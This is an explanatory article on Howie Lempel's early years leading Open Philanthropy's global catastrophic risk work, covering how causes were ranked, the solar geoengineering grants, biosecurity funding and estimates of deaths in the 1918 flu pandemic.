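# Howie Lempel's early work on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy

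## What was the program, and what was Howie Lempel's job in it?

Howie Lempel was the first Program Officer for Global Catastrophic Risks at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Program officers investigate an area and recommend grants in it. Lempel's area covered any risk bad enough to change humanity's long-term course for the worse, from a lasting slowdown in progress to extinction. These risks include severe pandemics and some of the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He was taking charge of this work by October 2014 and had left by April 2017. Between those dates, Open Philanthropy chose which risks to focus on, made its first grants to reduce them, and hired specialists to take the work further.

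### The organisation and its money

The money came from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. While setting it up in 2011, they met with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded in 2007, to ask for advice. The meeting led to GiveWell Labs, which Coefficient Giving's *Our History* describes as a joint effort to work out what someone with millions or even billions of dollars should fund.

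GiveWell's ordinary work was narrower than that. Its staff looked for charities that served the global poor and had strong evidence behind them, and recommended those charities to individual donors. In announcing Labs, GiveWell conceded that this research had kept to areas of focus declared in advance. The Labs staff could look into any cause (a problem area that a funder might commit to) anywhere in the world, including causes with weaker evidence. A charity that hands out bed nets can cite trials of them, but nobody can run a trial on averting a pandemic that has not happened, so a funder who wants to work on one has to rely much more on argument and expert judgement.

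The staff compared causes by importance (how much harm a problem does or could do, and to how many people), crowdedness (how much money and attention it already gets) and tractability (how far extra money or work could reduce it). Coefficient Giving says it first explored global catastrophic risks in 2013, about a year before Lempel took on the subject.

In August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky explained the change in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (2014). "Open" meant both open to many possible focus areas and open about the work, with the reasoning published for others to use. GiveWell and Good Ventures, partners in the project, wanted a name that belonged to neither. They also wanted to separate the project from GiveWell's charity recommendations, which it resembled less and less. Karnofsky wrote that the new name was so far only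 a brand, with a logo and a website, and that the staff still formally belonged to either GiveWell or Good Ventures.

Turning the brand into an organisation took much longer. Karnofsky hoped to finish the separation by the end of 2016, but it took more time than he expected, and he moved the target to the middle of 2017. Open Philanthropy became independent that year, dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it was advising several large donors besides Good Ventures. Lempel's whole first stint therefore came while Open Philanthropy was still legally a project of other organisations.

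For grants made in 2016, a staff investigator made the case and Karnofsky and Tuna gave approval, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. The recommendation still depended on a grant agreement and final checks. Good Ventures provided the money. When the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, a group concerned with who should govern attempts to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, received $500,000 in July 2015, Good Ventures recorded the grant in its own database under global catastrophic risks. Program officers recommended grants, and Lempel could not spend the money on his own authority.

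Spending was also low in his first years. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy recommended under $20 million of grants across all its causes in 2015 and over $100 million in 2016. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Lempel in 2017, he said the couple behind Open Philanthropy expected to give away about $8 billion in their lifetimes. A small staff was deciding where that money might go, and most of it had not yet been given away.

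### Lempel's post and the people around him

Lempel came to this from law and economics. His degree, from Wesleyan University, was in mathematical economics and social studies. He had worked as a research assistant on US economic policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and on white-collar crime at the Manhattan District Attorney's office. He then spent two years at Yale Law School, with summers as a public defender in Louisiana and at the American Civil Liberties Union, where he worked on lawsuits against prisons over their conditions. He left Yale to join Open Philanthropy while GiveWell was still incubating it, according to the short biography in 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*. (80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work.)

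Lempel's first assignment was to research and write about the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American non-profit. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, a post of 30 October, that Lempel "has been transitioning" to a role whose main responsibility was leading the work on global catastrophic risks. He was working on two relatively deep investigations, one into biosecurity (preventing or limiting harm from natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons) and one into geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). Both could include some preliminary grants. He was also conducting or managing lighter investigations of several other causes, including the risks of artificial intelligence.

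Before Lempel took on this work, Alexander Berger, now the organisation's chief executive, had been doing shallow and medium-depth investigations of both catastrophic risks and US policy. A shallow investigation was a brief look at a cause, based on some reading and a few expert conversations, that helped the staff decide whether to study it further. In 2014 Berger moved to US policy alone. He later wrote that Lempel "led our first work" on these risks "back in 2014". That slightly overstates Lempel's role, given Berger's own earlier investigations, but Lempel was the first person there to have the risks as his main job.

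Lempel's title of program officer only loosely fits the organisation's own idea of the role. GiveWell's *Deep investigations of new causes*, written while the project was still GiveWell Labs, describes a program officer as a person who works full-time on one particular cause and can therefore get to know it very well. Lempel was responsible for a whole category of causes. Karnofsky's October 2014 post describes his responsibilities without giving him the title, and the phrase "first Program Officer for Global Catastrophic Risks" comes from the staff biography that Open Philanthropy published when he returned in 2024. But he did hold the title during his first stint, since the organisation's page on a May 2016 grant calls him its Program Officer.

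The team around him was tiny. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, listed six people who were spending more than half their time on Open Philanthropy at the start of 2015:

- Lempel and Berger, who were mostly hiring staff and choosing causes, and who recommended a limited number of grants.
- David Roodman, who wrote in-depth reviews of the research literature. In late 2014 he was trying to quantify the danger from geomagnetic storms, the disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that follow eruptions on the sun.
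- Nick Beckstead, who had just arrived from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He had already been doing shallow investigations of further catastrophic risks on contract.
- Karnofsky and Tuna, who worked on cause selection and oversight.

By the time Karnofsky wrote that review, the team had roughly doubled, and the work on catastrophic risks was being divided by cause. Daniel Dewey had joined to work full-time on artificial intelligence, and Beckstead and Karnofsky were both giving it a large part of their time. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, started in mid-2016. Karnofsky did not plan to prioritise any other catastrophic risk that year, apart from occasional one-off grants. By the following year's review, Claire Zabel was looking into the other risks, particularly climate change and nuclear weapons policy.

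That left less for a generalist in charge of the whole category. In his plans for 2016, Karnofsky assigned work by name to Dewey, Beckstead, Berger and himself, and did not mention Lempel. The arrival of specialists may have ended Lempel's job, but the staffing is the only evidence for it. The exact date of his departure is unclear. Open Philanthropy's *iGEM synthetic biology safety and security 2016* shows that he was still in the job when the organisation wrote up its May 2016 grant to iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. By April 2017 Open Philanthropy was describing him as its former program officer, and that August Wiblin introduced him as having held the job "until recently".

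Karnofsky signed most of the public updates from these years, and he and his colleagues wrote nearly everything as "we". Readers can usually tell what Open Philanthropy thought about a risk, but only occasionally who on the staff thought it first. Lempel speaks for himself at length only in the 2017 interview.

### The work from day to day

*Howie Lempel on why we aren't worried enough about the next pandemic* (Wiblin and Lempel, 2017), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, covers what a grantmaker does in roughly the first twenty minutes of its two and a half hours. Lempel remembered Open Philanthropy as a brand-new organisation, part large foundation and part small startup, where everybody was "a bit of a generalist".

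The staff began with a huge list of candidate causes, and Lempel was one of the people who took a quick look at each. He read enough to learn the basics and then talked to perhaps two or three experts. He wanted to know what the problem was, what people were already doing about it, which promising solutions nobody was working on, and what a philanthropist could add. Choosing causes this way was his main work for about the first year.

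Lempel spent more time on the causes that survived. He described trying to find, as fast as he could, the main open questions that would determine whether Open Philanthropy should enter the field. Then he searched online and in the academic literature for people who could answer them, and called them. The choice of questions matters a good deal, because a newcomer who picks the wrong ones will be no better able to decide, even with excellent answers.

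For the most promising causes, he had to look for things to fund. He went to conferences, met as many people in the field as he could, and tried to understand what part each organisation played in it. He looked for existing groups whose work Open Philanthropy would like to see expand, and for kinds of organisation that the field should have but lacked.

Lempel also had to recruit a specialist in areas where Open Philanthropy wanted one to run a larger program. He did not consider himself a specialist. He had no training in biology, and he contrasted "whatever amount of expertise I can get in a few months" with that of people who had spent years building knowledge and contacts. He saw hiring and grantmaking as much the same, since in both the foundation bets on someone and then lets them do the work. He told Wiblin that for most of his time at Open Philanthropy, learning about the biosecurity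 field, starting to set a strategy and hiring a specialist took priority over grants in that area.

Lempel thought that a grantmaker learns things about a cause that an outside researcher would miss. Knowing that the organisation would eventually have to make grants made him somewhat more disciplined. He also had to ask practical questions, such as how much money a field could absorb, or whether everyone else had a good reason to neglect it. He said that some of those reasons come out only in conversation with potential grantees.

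But potential grantees may not be candid with a funder. Wiblin asked Lempel whether people had sucked up to him, and whether it was hard to know whom to trust. Lempel said yes, and called it one of the hardest parts of working for a foundation. The funder has a lot of power, so people want to please it, and it takes a great deal of work before they feel able to be honest or give negative feedback.

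Lempel described this as a problem of relationships, but it also affects how far to trust the research. Open Philanthropy was choosing causes largely based on conversations with people in the field, some of whom stood to gain if it chose theirs. Someone who runs a small policy group is probably the best-informed person to ask whether the group's field could use another million dollars, but is also very unlikely to say no. Lempel's remedy was to build trust slowly, which seems right, but the first pass allowed only two or three conversations per cause, which left little room to do that.

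Wiblin said at the start of the interview that Open Philanthropy was the biggest donor to 80,000 Hours, so a grantee was questioning a former grantmaker about the grantee's own funder. The tone is friendly throughout. Lempel called joining Open Philanthropy one of the best career decisions he had made, and said he thought its work had a large impact. His account of how he spent his days is specific enough to be useful, and he had little reason to distort it, but his judgment of the work's impact needs support from other sources.

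### His return in 2024

Lempel later joined 80,000 Hours and became its chief of staff. In May 2022 he succeeded Ben Todd, who had led the organisation for ten years, as chief executive, on the recommendation of its board (80,000 Hours, 2022). He also served as interim chief executive of Effective Ventures UK, a British charity in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Both organisations were major grantees of Open Philanthropy, so for some years he was on the grantee's side of the relationship he had described to Wiblin.

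In November 2023, 80,000 Hours announced that Lempel was leaving for a position at Open Philanthropy. Berger had hired him as a senior adviser on global catastrophic risks, and he started at the beginning of 2024. Berger reported in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that within weeks Lempel had become interim Managing Director for global catastrophic risks. The subject he had once covered with a few part-time colleagues now had its own teams, including ones for biosecurity and building up the wider field, and its head ranked alongside the managing director for global health and wellbeing. Berger wrote that both men wanted time to try out the arrangement, and that he hoped to make the appointment permanent afterwards.

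*Howie Lempel*, a page on the website of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists him as a board member and his leadership roles at Open Philanthropy as past positions. He now consults for and advises people and organisations preparing for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

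## How did the program choose among catastrophic risks?

In May 2013 Karnofsky listed the most worrying threats to global progress that he knew of, in a post that Open Philanthropy later moved to its own blog. His seven entries included familiar threats, such as a natural pandemic or climate change, and much vaguer ones, such as an oppressive government gaining power over much of the world or innovation slowing to a stop. He put nuclear weapons, biological weapons and artificial intelligence into a single entry, as technologies that could make wars, terrorism and accidents more dangerous. He thought the odds of any of the seven killing everyone within a century were quite low.

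To choose among risks, the staff ran shallow investigations, studied a few causes in more depth, and then published a ranking. Berger's June 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, gives the fullest account of their reasoning. By then the staff had published shallow investigations of climate change, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity and geomagnetic storms. They had also studied geoengineering research in more depth and held further conversations about biosecurity.

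Berger admitted the search was far from comprehensive. The staff often looked at a cause because they suspected other funders had neglected it, or because someone in their network had suggested a specific idea. Most of the people they could find who compared catastrophic risks had links to the effective altruism community, as did GiveWell. A fairly small circle had therefore shaped the list before anyone applied the criteria.

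Coefficient Giving's *Governance of Solar Radiation Management* is a typical shallow investigation. It covers the basic questions that Lempel described and then lists some that the staff had not answered, such as whether public discussion of cooling the planet makes people more or less willing to cut emissions. The staff drew on four major reports and on conversations with eight experts between 2012 and 2014. That is more than the two or three Lempel remembered as usual, but some of the conversations were part of wider investigations of climate change and geoengineering.

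### The three criteria

Most natural global catastrophes are so rare that Berger put their average toll at perhaps hundreds or thousands of deaths a year, far fewer than many ordinary diseases cause. The case for the importance of catastrophic risks therefore depended on new technologies, which might make a catastrophe much more likely, and on how much moral weight a funder gives to future generations.

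The strongest argument for working on global catastrophic risks was that the field was not crowded. Berger argued that insurers and governments tend to ignore very unlikely events, and that the people who would gain most from preventing a catastrophe have not been born, so they cannot hold anyone to account. The benefits to people alive today are spread so thinly that no particular group has much reason to lobby for prevention. A foundation can wait longer for results than most institutions. If the risks were worth worrying about at all, a new funder might find some easy opportunities that nobody had taken.

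Tractability was weak because people have little experience with such events and may have to get the response right the first time. A funder would also struggle to know whether it was reducing the risk. Berger tentatively concluded that importance and low crowdedness outweighed these problems. He gave no weights or calculation, so it is hard to say how low tractability would have had to be to change his mind. Low tractability could be decisive for individual risks. For example, he marked down volcanic eruptions largely because nobody could prevent them and forecasting was poor.

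### How many deaths count as a catastrophe?

The definition of a global catastrophic risk refers to humanity's long-term course, which nobody can measure, so the staff needed a heuristic that was easier to apply. In his interview with Wiblin, Lempel said they looked for events that could cause "something like hundreds of millions of deaths in a short period of time".

That threshold is far below extinction. In August 2015, Beckstead argued in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* against funders concentrating almost entirely on preventing extinction. Some people concerned with the very long-term future favoured that approach because they thought humanity would eventually recover from anything less. Beckstead compared the chance of extinction with the chance of a lesser catastrophe multiplied by the chance that civilisation never fully recovers from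 it. For illustration, if the lesser catastrophe were 50 times as likely as extinction and carried a 2% chance of no full recovery, the two would pose an equal threat to the long-term future. Beckstead gave no numbers of his own, but guessed that the two totals were roughly comparable for every risk except possibly AI.

The case for the lower threshold depends largely on the chance that civilisation would not recover from a catastrophe. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population on the estimates Beckstead used, and the 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed 5% or less. Civilisation survived all of them. Beckstead replied that these are very few cases, that the worst of them came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, and that historians do not agree on what caused that progress. These are good reasons not to assume recovery, but much weaker reasons to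 think the chance of failure is as high as 2%. If the chance were one in 10,000, the case for the lower threshold would mostly disappear.

### Are natural risks smaller than human-caused ones?

Berger tentatively concluded that natural risks were smaller, arguing from how long humanity has survived. If humans had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting 300,000 years, or 30 such periods, would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%. Since humans are still here, the natural risk is probably lower than that. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, so there is no such record for them.

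He also had figures for particular hazards. The US National Research Council put the yearly chance of an asteroid impact like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs at 1 in 100 million, and of an impact that might cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000, or about 1 in 7,000 per century. But NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids of that second size and found none on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries, which left a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000 for the coming century. Volcanoes looked like a greater risk, because eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures seemed to happen at most once every 10,000 years, which put the chance per century at under 1%.

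The obvious objection to the survival argument is that observers necessarily live in places that have escaped destruction, so Earth's long survival does not show that destruction is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) make this point in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Berger noted that the problem can make this kind of reasoning suspect, and he relied on the figures for individual hazards as a check.

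Five years later, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) examined both the argument and the objection in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They asked which values of μ would make humanity's survival too unlikely to be plausible. Given 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, a rate above 1 in 14,000 a year would mean at most about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, and a rate above 1 in 87,000 would mean less than a one-in-ten chance. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000.

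Berger's example comes to about 1 in 95,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 0.9^20, or 12%, so a record of that length does not quite rule out the rate even at the one-in-ten level. The chance of surviving two million years would be below one in a billion. With the longer record, the argument is therefore much stronger than it appears from Berger's 4%, provided that early humans faced roughly the same natural hazards as people do now.

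To answer the objection, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species might take to become capable of studying its own past. In their simplest model, this happens by chance at a constant rate. If extinction rates were very high, the few species that got that far would mostly have done so early and have a short history to look back on, whereas humans have a long one. Even if observers take extremely long to appear in the model, the bounds change by less than a factor of two.

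The objection succeeds if becoming an observer takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, because every observer would then have a long history whatever the risk. The team found this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied widely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledged in their *Author Correction* (2019) that Open Philanthropy helped fund the study, but anyone can check the main calculation in a few lines.

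These bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) relay risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the bounds do not account for how natural hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. For example, air travel can now spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley.

A bigger problem with using the survival argument to choose causes is that it puts an upper limit only on the risk of extinction, whereas the program's threshold was hundreds of millions of deaths. Humanity could survive many disasters of that size, so its survival so far doesn't show that they are rare. The figures on individual hazards matter more, but they give a less clear result. Asteroids look very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this century. For volcanoes, Berger had only a ceiling of 1% per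 century, and the true chance could be well below it, so it is unclear how they compare with his leading contenders, for which he guessed 1% or more over the next 50 to 100 years. His first choice was biosecurity, and he thought natural pandemics were probably the greatest current threat within it.

### The March 2015 ranking

In June 2014, Berger ranked biosecurity first, then geoengineering, then AI, though he had low confidence in this order and Karnofsky rated AI more highly. The organisation's ranking followed on 11 March 2015, in GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update*. Karnofsky wrote it, according to Coefficient Giving's blog index. Lempel was leading the work on these risks by then, but the post mentions him only as one of two people who went to an AI conference, so it is unclear how much he contributed to the ranking.

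The original goal for 2014 was to commit to a small number of causes, probably at $5 million to $30 million a year each. Karnofsky replaced this with a longer list of causes and more freedom to wait for a good opportunity. He wanted to be close to at least one "big bet" within six months, meaning a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million.

The program ranked biosecurity first. It placed geoengineering, AI, geomagnetic storms, and projects that might reduce several risks at once, such as making the food supply more secure, in a second group. Karnofsky thought that the risks in this group were serious and that useful work on them lacked funding. But the staff either had important questions left to answer or did not know of enough projects to keep someone busy full-time.

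The ranking depended partly on staffing. Karnofsky distinguished causes that need a specialist from causes that suit a "broad" approach, in which a generalist looks for outstanding grants in several fields at once. He wanted a specialist for biosecurity because it was a large, complicated field with many possible grantees. Geoengineering had few researchers or organisations, so a specialist might have to persuade people to start projects before there was much to fund, and he was unsure whether that would be wise. A field could therefore rank lower because it was too small to occupy a full-time employee, even if the danger was large.

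The other risks ranked lower either because they were highly unlikely to cause a massive disruption within a century, or because the staff had found fewer useful things to do that others were not already doing. These probabilities were very rough. When a reader asked what "somewhat conjunctive" meant in the public summary, Karnofsky explained that it described scenarios that require several specific events to happen together, which makes them less likely, other things being equal. He added that for the most uncertain risks, the staff had little else to judge by.

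Nuclear weapons ranked lower because the field was more crowded. Berger had accepted that they could do as much harm as his leading contenders, but foundations were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security. He knew of no other risk except climate change that received more than single-digit millions. Crowdedness mainly meant philanthropic spending, since biosecurity counted as uncrowded despite receiving about $5 billion a year from the US government. That focus is defensible because foundations can pay for things that governments cannot, but tens of millions is still small compared with the harm a nuclear war could do. Berger left open whether the funding had important gaps.

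Geomagnetic storms were hard to rank because the experts disagreed. One consultant warned that a once-in-200-years storm could black out the world for years. Another estimate was that a storm of about that size would leave around 10% of Americans without power for between two weeks and two years. Roodman's investigation was meant to settle the matter, and in July 2015 he published a post titled *Geomagnetic Storms: History's Surprising, if Tentative, Reassurance*. By September he had finished his report, and Open Philanthropy said only that it might look into research on sturdier electrical grids at some point.

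Open Philanthropy did a shallow investigation of atomically precise manufacturing, a still hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom, but did not prioritize it further. Karnofsky did not say in either of his 2015 updates whether this was because the risk seemed too unlikely or because there seemed to be too little useful work to do.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering, also known as solar radiation management, would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Berger saw two reasons to work on it. Climate change might turn out much worse than expected, and geoengineering could be a cheap and fast response. It might also be cheap enough for a small country to try alone, which could lead to conflict.

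Coefficient Giving's shallow investigation describes four ways things could go wrong. Governments might fail to use the technology when they should, use it when they should not, stop using it abruptly and cause rapid warming, or fight over it. Better rules would help in all four cases, so a funder could support work on governance without favouring the technology.

The field was also tiny. Berger's rough survey found that solar geoengineering research received about $10 million a year worldwide, mostly from governments, and that only a fraction of that went to governance. The main argument against getting involved was "technological lock-in", the idea that research creates a group of people with an interest in more research, and eventually in using the technology, whether or not using it is a good idea. The staff thought the benefits of better governance outweighed this risk.

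The $500,000 grant to the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative in July 2015 followed from this reasoning. The Environmental Defense Fund, the Royal Society and the World Academy of Sciences had launched the initiative in 2010 to promote discussion of the subject, especially in developing countries, and it took no side on whether to use the technology. Open Philanthropy believed that the initiative had very little money left, that its past funders would not renew their support, and that nobody else was likely to give this much. The budget set aside $230,000 for staff and consultants, $145,000 for seven meetings in regions from the Caribbean to South Asia, and the rest for follow-up work and outreach.

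The staff listed several ways the grant could fail or do harm. It might build more support for geoengineering than the technology deserved, or lead to rules so strict that they blocked useful research. Scientists and officials from developing countries might have better uses for their time, and their involvement might not improve the eventual rules. The subject was also controversial enough that the grant could damage Open Philanthropy's reputation. The staff did not consider these risks serious enough to stop the grant. Their stated expectations were modest. They expected the meetings to be reasonably well attended and some participants to stay involved afterward. Geoengineering was one of Lempel's two deep investigations in late 2014, but the grant page doesn't list an investigator, so his part in the decision is not on record.

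Two months later, geoengineering lost its priority. In GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (September 2015), Karnofsky named biosecurity and AI as the top priorities for the next six months. In his account of the work on catastrophic risks, he mentioned geoengineering only when quoting the priorities from March.

The grants continued anyway. In May 2016, $76,234 went to the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment at American University, for a meeting of academics on what geoengineering could learn from the governance of other new technologies. The forum had asked for the money. Open Philanthropy saw a significant chance that the meeting would have no significant effect on the wider field, and regarded that as a normal risk of field-building (funding people, meetings and institutions so that a small field can grow). Larger grants came later, as recorded in Good Ventures' *Showing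 grants tagged "Solar Radiation Management"* and Good Ventures' *American University — Solar Geoengineering Initiative*:

| Award date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative | $500,000 |
| May 2016 | American University, Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment | $76,234 |
| December 2016 | Harvard University, Solar Geoengineering Research Program | $2,500,000 |
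| March 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $776,095 |
| September 2017 | Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative | $2,000,000 |
| October 2021 | The Degrees Initiative (the same group, renamed) | $7,000,000 |
| September 2022 | American University, new solar geoengineering initiative | $200,000 |

About 96% of this money came after the cause lost its priority. The most likely explanation is that the ranking affected how staff spent their limited time more than where the money went. Claire Zabel, then a research analyst, handled the Harvard grant through conversations and emails with the two people who ran the program, which is much less work than finding and hiring a specialist.

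It is hard to tell what the grants achieved. When the governance initiative received its second grant in 2017, Open Philanthropy's *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative — General Support (2017)* repeated the original case and called the risks and reservations "largely unchanged". The only sign of the meetings on that page is a photograph of a workshop in Bangkok. For the Harvard grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) recorded an 80% chance that it would consider the grant a success in ten years, which would be around the end of 2026. The Harvard program has since funded research proposals of its own, and the UCLA School of Law's *Earth System Interventions Law and Policy Project* lists Coefficient Giving as a past supporter. Both programs outlasted their first grants, but the grants were meant to improve decisions about solar geoengineering, and no government has yet had to decide whether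 to use it on a global scale.

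## Why did biosecurity come first, and what did the early grants do?

Biosecurity ranked first in both 2014 and 2015. In the March 2015 ranking, Open Philanthropy judged it the most threatening risk on the list, with the possible exception of AI, and was fairly convinced that there were real opportunities to prepare better. Its weak point, for a funder looking for neglected work, was that the field was already crowded. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, roughly 500 times the spending Berger could find on solar geoengineering research worldwide.

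### Was biosecurity really neglected?

Lempel gave Wiblin two answers. One was that almost none of the money paid for policy advocacy or think tanks. Government agencies often can't campaign for better government policy, and they have trouble working on some very sensitive questions. Lempel wanted private money in the field to hold governments accountable. Berger had made the related point in 2014 that a small amount of philanthropy might influence how a government spends a much larger amount.

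Lempel's other answer was that governments paid too little attention to the worst cases. Congress has to renew most agencies' funding every couple of years, which makes it hard for officials to focus on something that probably won't happen soon. Much of the spending also goes to general public health, which helps in a pandemic but isn't what someone concerned only with global catastrophes would fund first.

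There is good evidence that biosecurity had little private funding. Berger knew of only one US foundation active in the field, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. In October 2014, Lempel and Beckstead called Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a researcher at the Center for Health Security, a think tank then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. The notes, published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gigi Kwik Gronvall* (2014), also list the MacArthur and Smith Richardson foundations as funders. Gronvall told them that the Sloan Foundation, once the leading funder of biosecurity research, had largely left the field.

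The independent sector was small. Open Philanthropy considered Gronvall's employer the leading US think tank in the field. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) puts the center's annual budget at $5.3 million, about a tenth of one percent of what the government had spent in 2012. Much of the budget came from government grants and contracts, which Open Philanthropy thought limited the center's independence.

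The claim about the worst cases is weaker. Open Philanthropy knew of little or no recent work aimed specifically at catastrophic pandemics. Yet when it funded the center in 2017, it accepted that about two-thirds of the center's money and staff time would go to general health security. It reasoned that small and catastrophic emergencies both require many of the same systems, such as those for spotting outbreaks and distributing medicines. If so, part of the government's $5 billion also bought protection against the worst cases, whether or not officials intended it. Lempel was probably right that few people were planning for a catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that governments were spending almost nothing that would help in one.

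The Ebola outbreak in West Africa had drawn attention to epidemics, which could also have brought more funders into the field. Open Philanthropy found it hard to predict how much new money would follow, but said in March 2015 that it would be surprised if other funders soon paid for most of the promising work.

### The 1918 comparison

Lempel's main evidence that a natural pandemic could reach the program's threshold of hundreds of millions of deaths was the 1918 flu, which he told Wiblin killed about 3% to 5% of the world's population. The same share of the 2017 population of about 7.5 billion would have been 225 million to 375 million people. Lempel concluded that a once-in-a-century pandemic might reach the threshold. He added that experts disagreed about whether a similar outbreak would be as deadly now, since health care has improved but diseases travel faster.

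His range is towards the top of the published estimates. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) compares figures from Patterson and Pyle (1991), Johnson and Mueller (2002), and Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2018). Applying each share to the 2017 population gives very different results:

| Estimate | Deaths in the 1918 pandemic | Share of world population | Same share of 7.5 billion people |
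|---|---|---|---|
| Spreeuwenberg and colleagues | 17.4 million | 0.95% | about 70 million |
| Patterson and Pyle | 24.7–39.3 million | 1.3–2.1% | about 100–160 million |
| Johnson and Mueller, main figure | 50 million | 2.7% | about 200 million |
| Johnson and Mueller, upper figure | 100 million | 5.4% | about 400 million |

A team at Nivel, a Dutch health research institute, used death records to produce the lowest estimate. Nivel's *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* argues that any total above 25 million is highly unlikely because it would require average death rates well above those in the countries with data. It also attributes part of India's enormous death toll in those years to malaria and famine.

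But death records from that period can be badly incomplete. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, reported that estimates based on Japan's death records put the loss at less than 0.9% of the population, while population counts implied a loss of more than 3.6%. If records elsewhere in Asia missed deaths on that scale, the low global total is too low. Lempel's range could still be right, but 3% is a high starting point for it.

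Scaling up also assumes that people now would die at the same rate as people in 1918. Christopher Murray and colleagues dropped that assumption in a study covered by the news report *Study* (2006) from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. They found that death rates in 1918 varied 31-fold, from 0.25% in Wisconsin to 7.8% in part of central India, and that income explained about half of the variation. Using 2004 incomes, they estimated that a similar pandemic would kill between 51 million and 81 million people, 96% of them in developing countries.

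Michael Osterholm, the centre's director, objected that rich countries have almost no spare hospital capacity and depend on just-in-time supplies. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, also thought the projections might be optimistic. Even if the true number were twice the median of 62 million, it would be 124 million, not far above 100 million. The reading list published with Lempel's interview includes this estimate, but neither he nor Wiblin mentioned it when they discussed 1918.

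A repeat of 1918 might therefore fall short of the program's threshold. Lempel also argued that catastrophes caused by people were a bigger concern for the long-run future than natural ones, because biotechnology was becoming more powerful and easier to use. This argument matters more if the lower estimates for 1918 are right. It is also much harder to check because, as he acknowledged, there had been few accidents or attacks to learn from.

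COVID-19, which came later, did not meet the program's threshold for a global catastrophe. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million deaths that countries reported as COVID-19. The excess deaths equal roughly 0.3% of the world's population, a tenth of Lempel's lower figure for 1918. At its peak, the pandemic erased nearly a decade of gains in global life expectancy, but by 2023 life expectancy was only slightly below its 2019 level.

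The COVID-19 pandemic supported what Lempel had said about preparation. In 2017 he warned that the WHO had very few people to respond to outbreaks and that there was no automatic plan for other countries to help. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) called the world "woefully unprepared" for COVID-19 and described the pandemic as a warning shot. The pandemic is strong evidence that governments had left useful work undone, though one pandemic can't show how likely a much worse one is.

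### The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense

In April 2015 Good Ventures gave $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a bipartisan group of former American officials and politicians. Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, a former Secretary of Homeland Security, chaired the panel. It held four meetings in Washington, where experts presented and answered the panelists' questions. Its staff then drafted a report on how US policy should change.

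Open Philanthropy heard about the panel in November 2014 from Bruce Altevogt, a senior program officer at the Institute of Medicine. Lempel attended the first three meetings and had a generally positive impression of the staff, presentations and attendees. Open Philanthropy also spoke with the panel's staff and other potential funders.

The panel expected to spend about $570,000 in all. The largest item was $196,000 in honoraria, at roughly $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event. It also budgeted $104,000 for public relations firms and $102,500 for salaries. By early February 2015, the panel had held two meetings but raised only about $125,000. It delayed the third meeting, and its staff said they would have to pause without more money. Later that month, Good Ventures indicated that it would cover the shortfall.

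The panel had already postponed a meeting, which is unusually good evidence of room for more funding and stronger than a potential grantee's word that it needs money. Room for more funding means that the panel would achieve more with the grant than with only the money it could get elsewhere. Open Philanthropy guessed that without more funds, the panel would have cancelled its last two meetings and tried to publish a limited version of its report.

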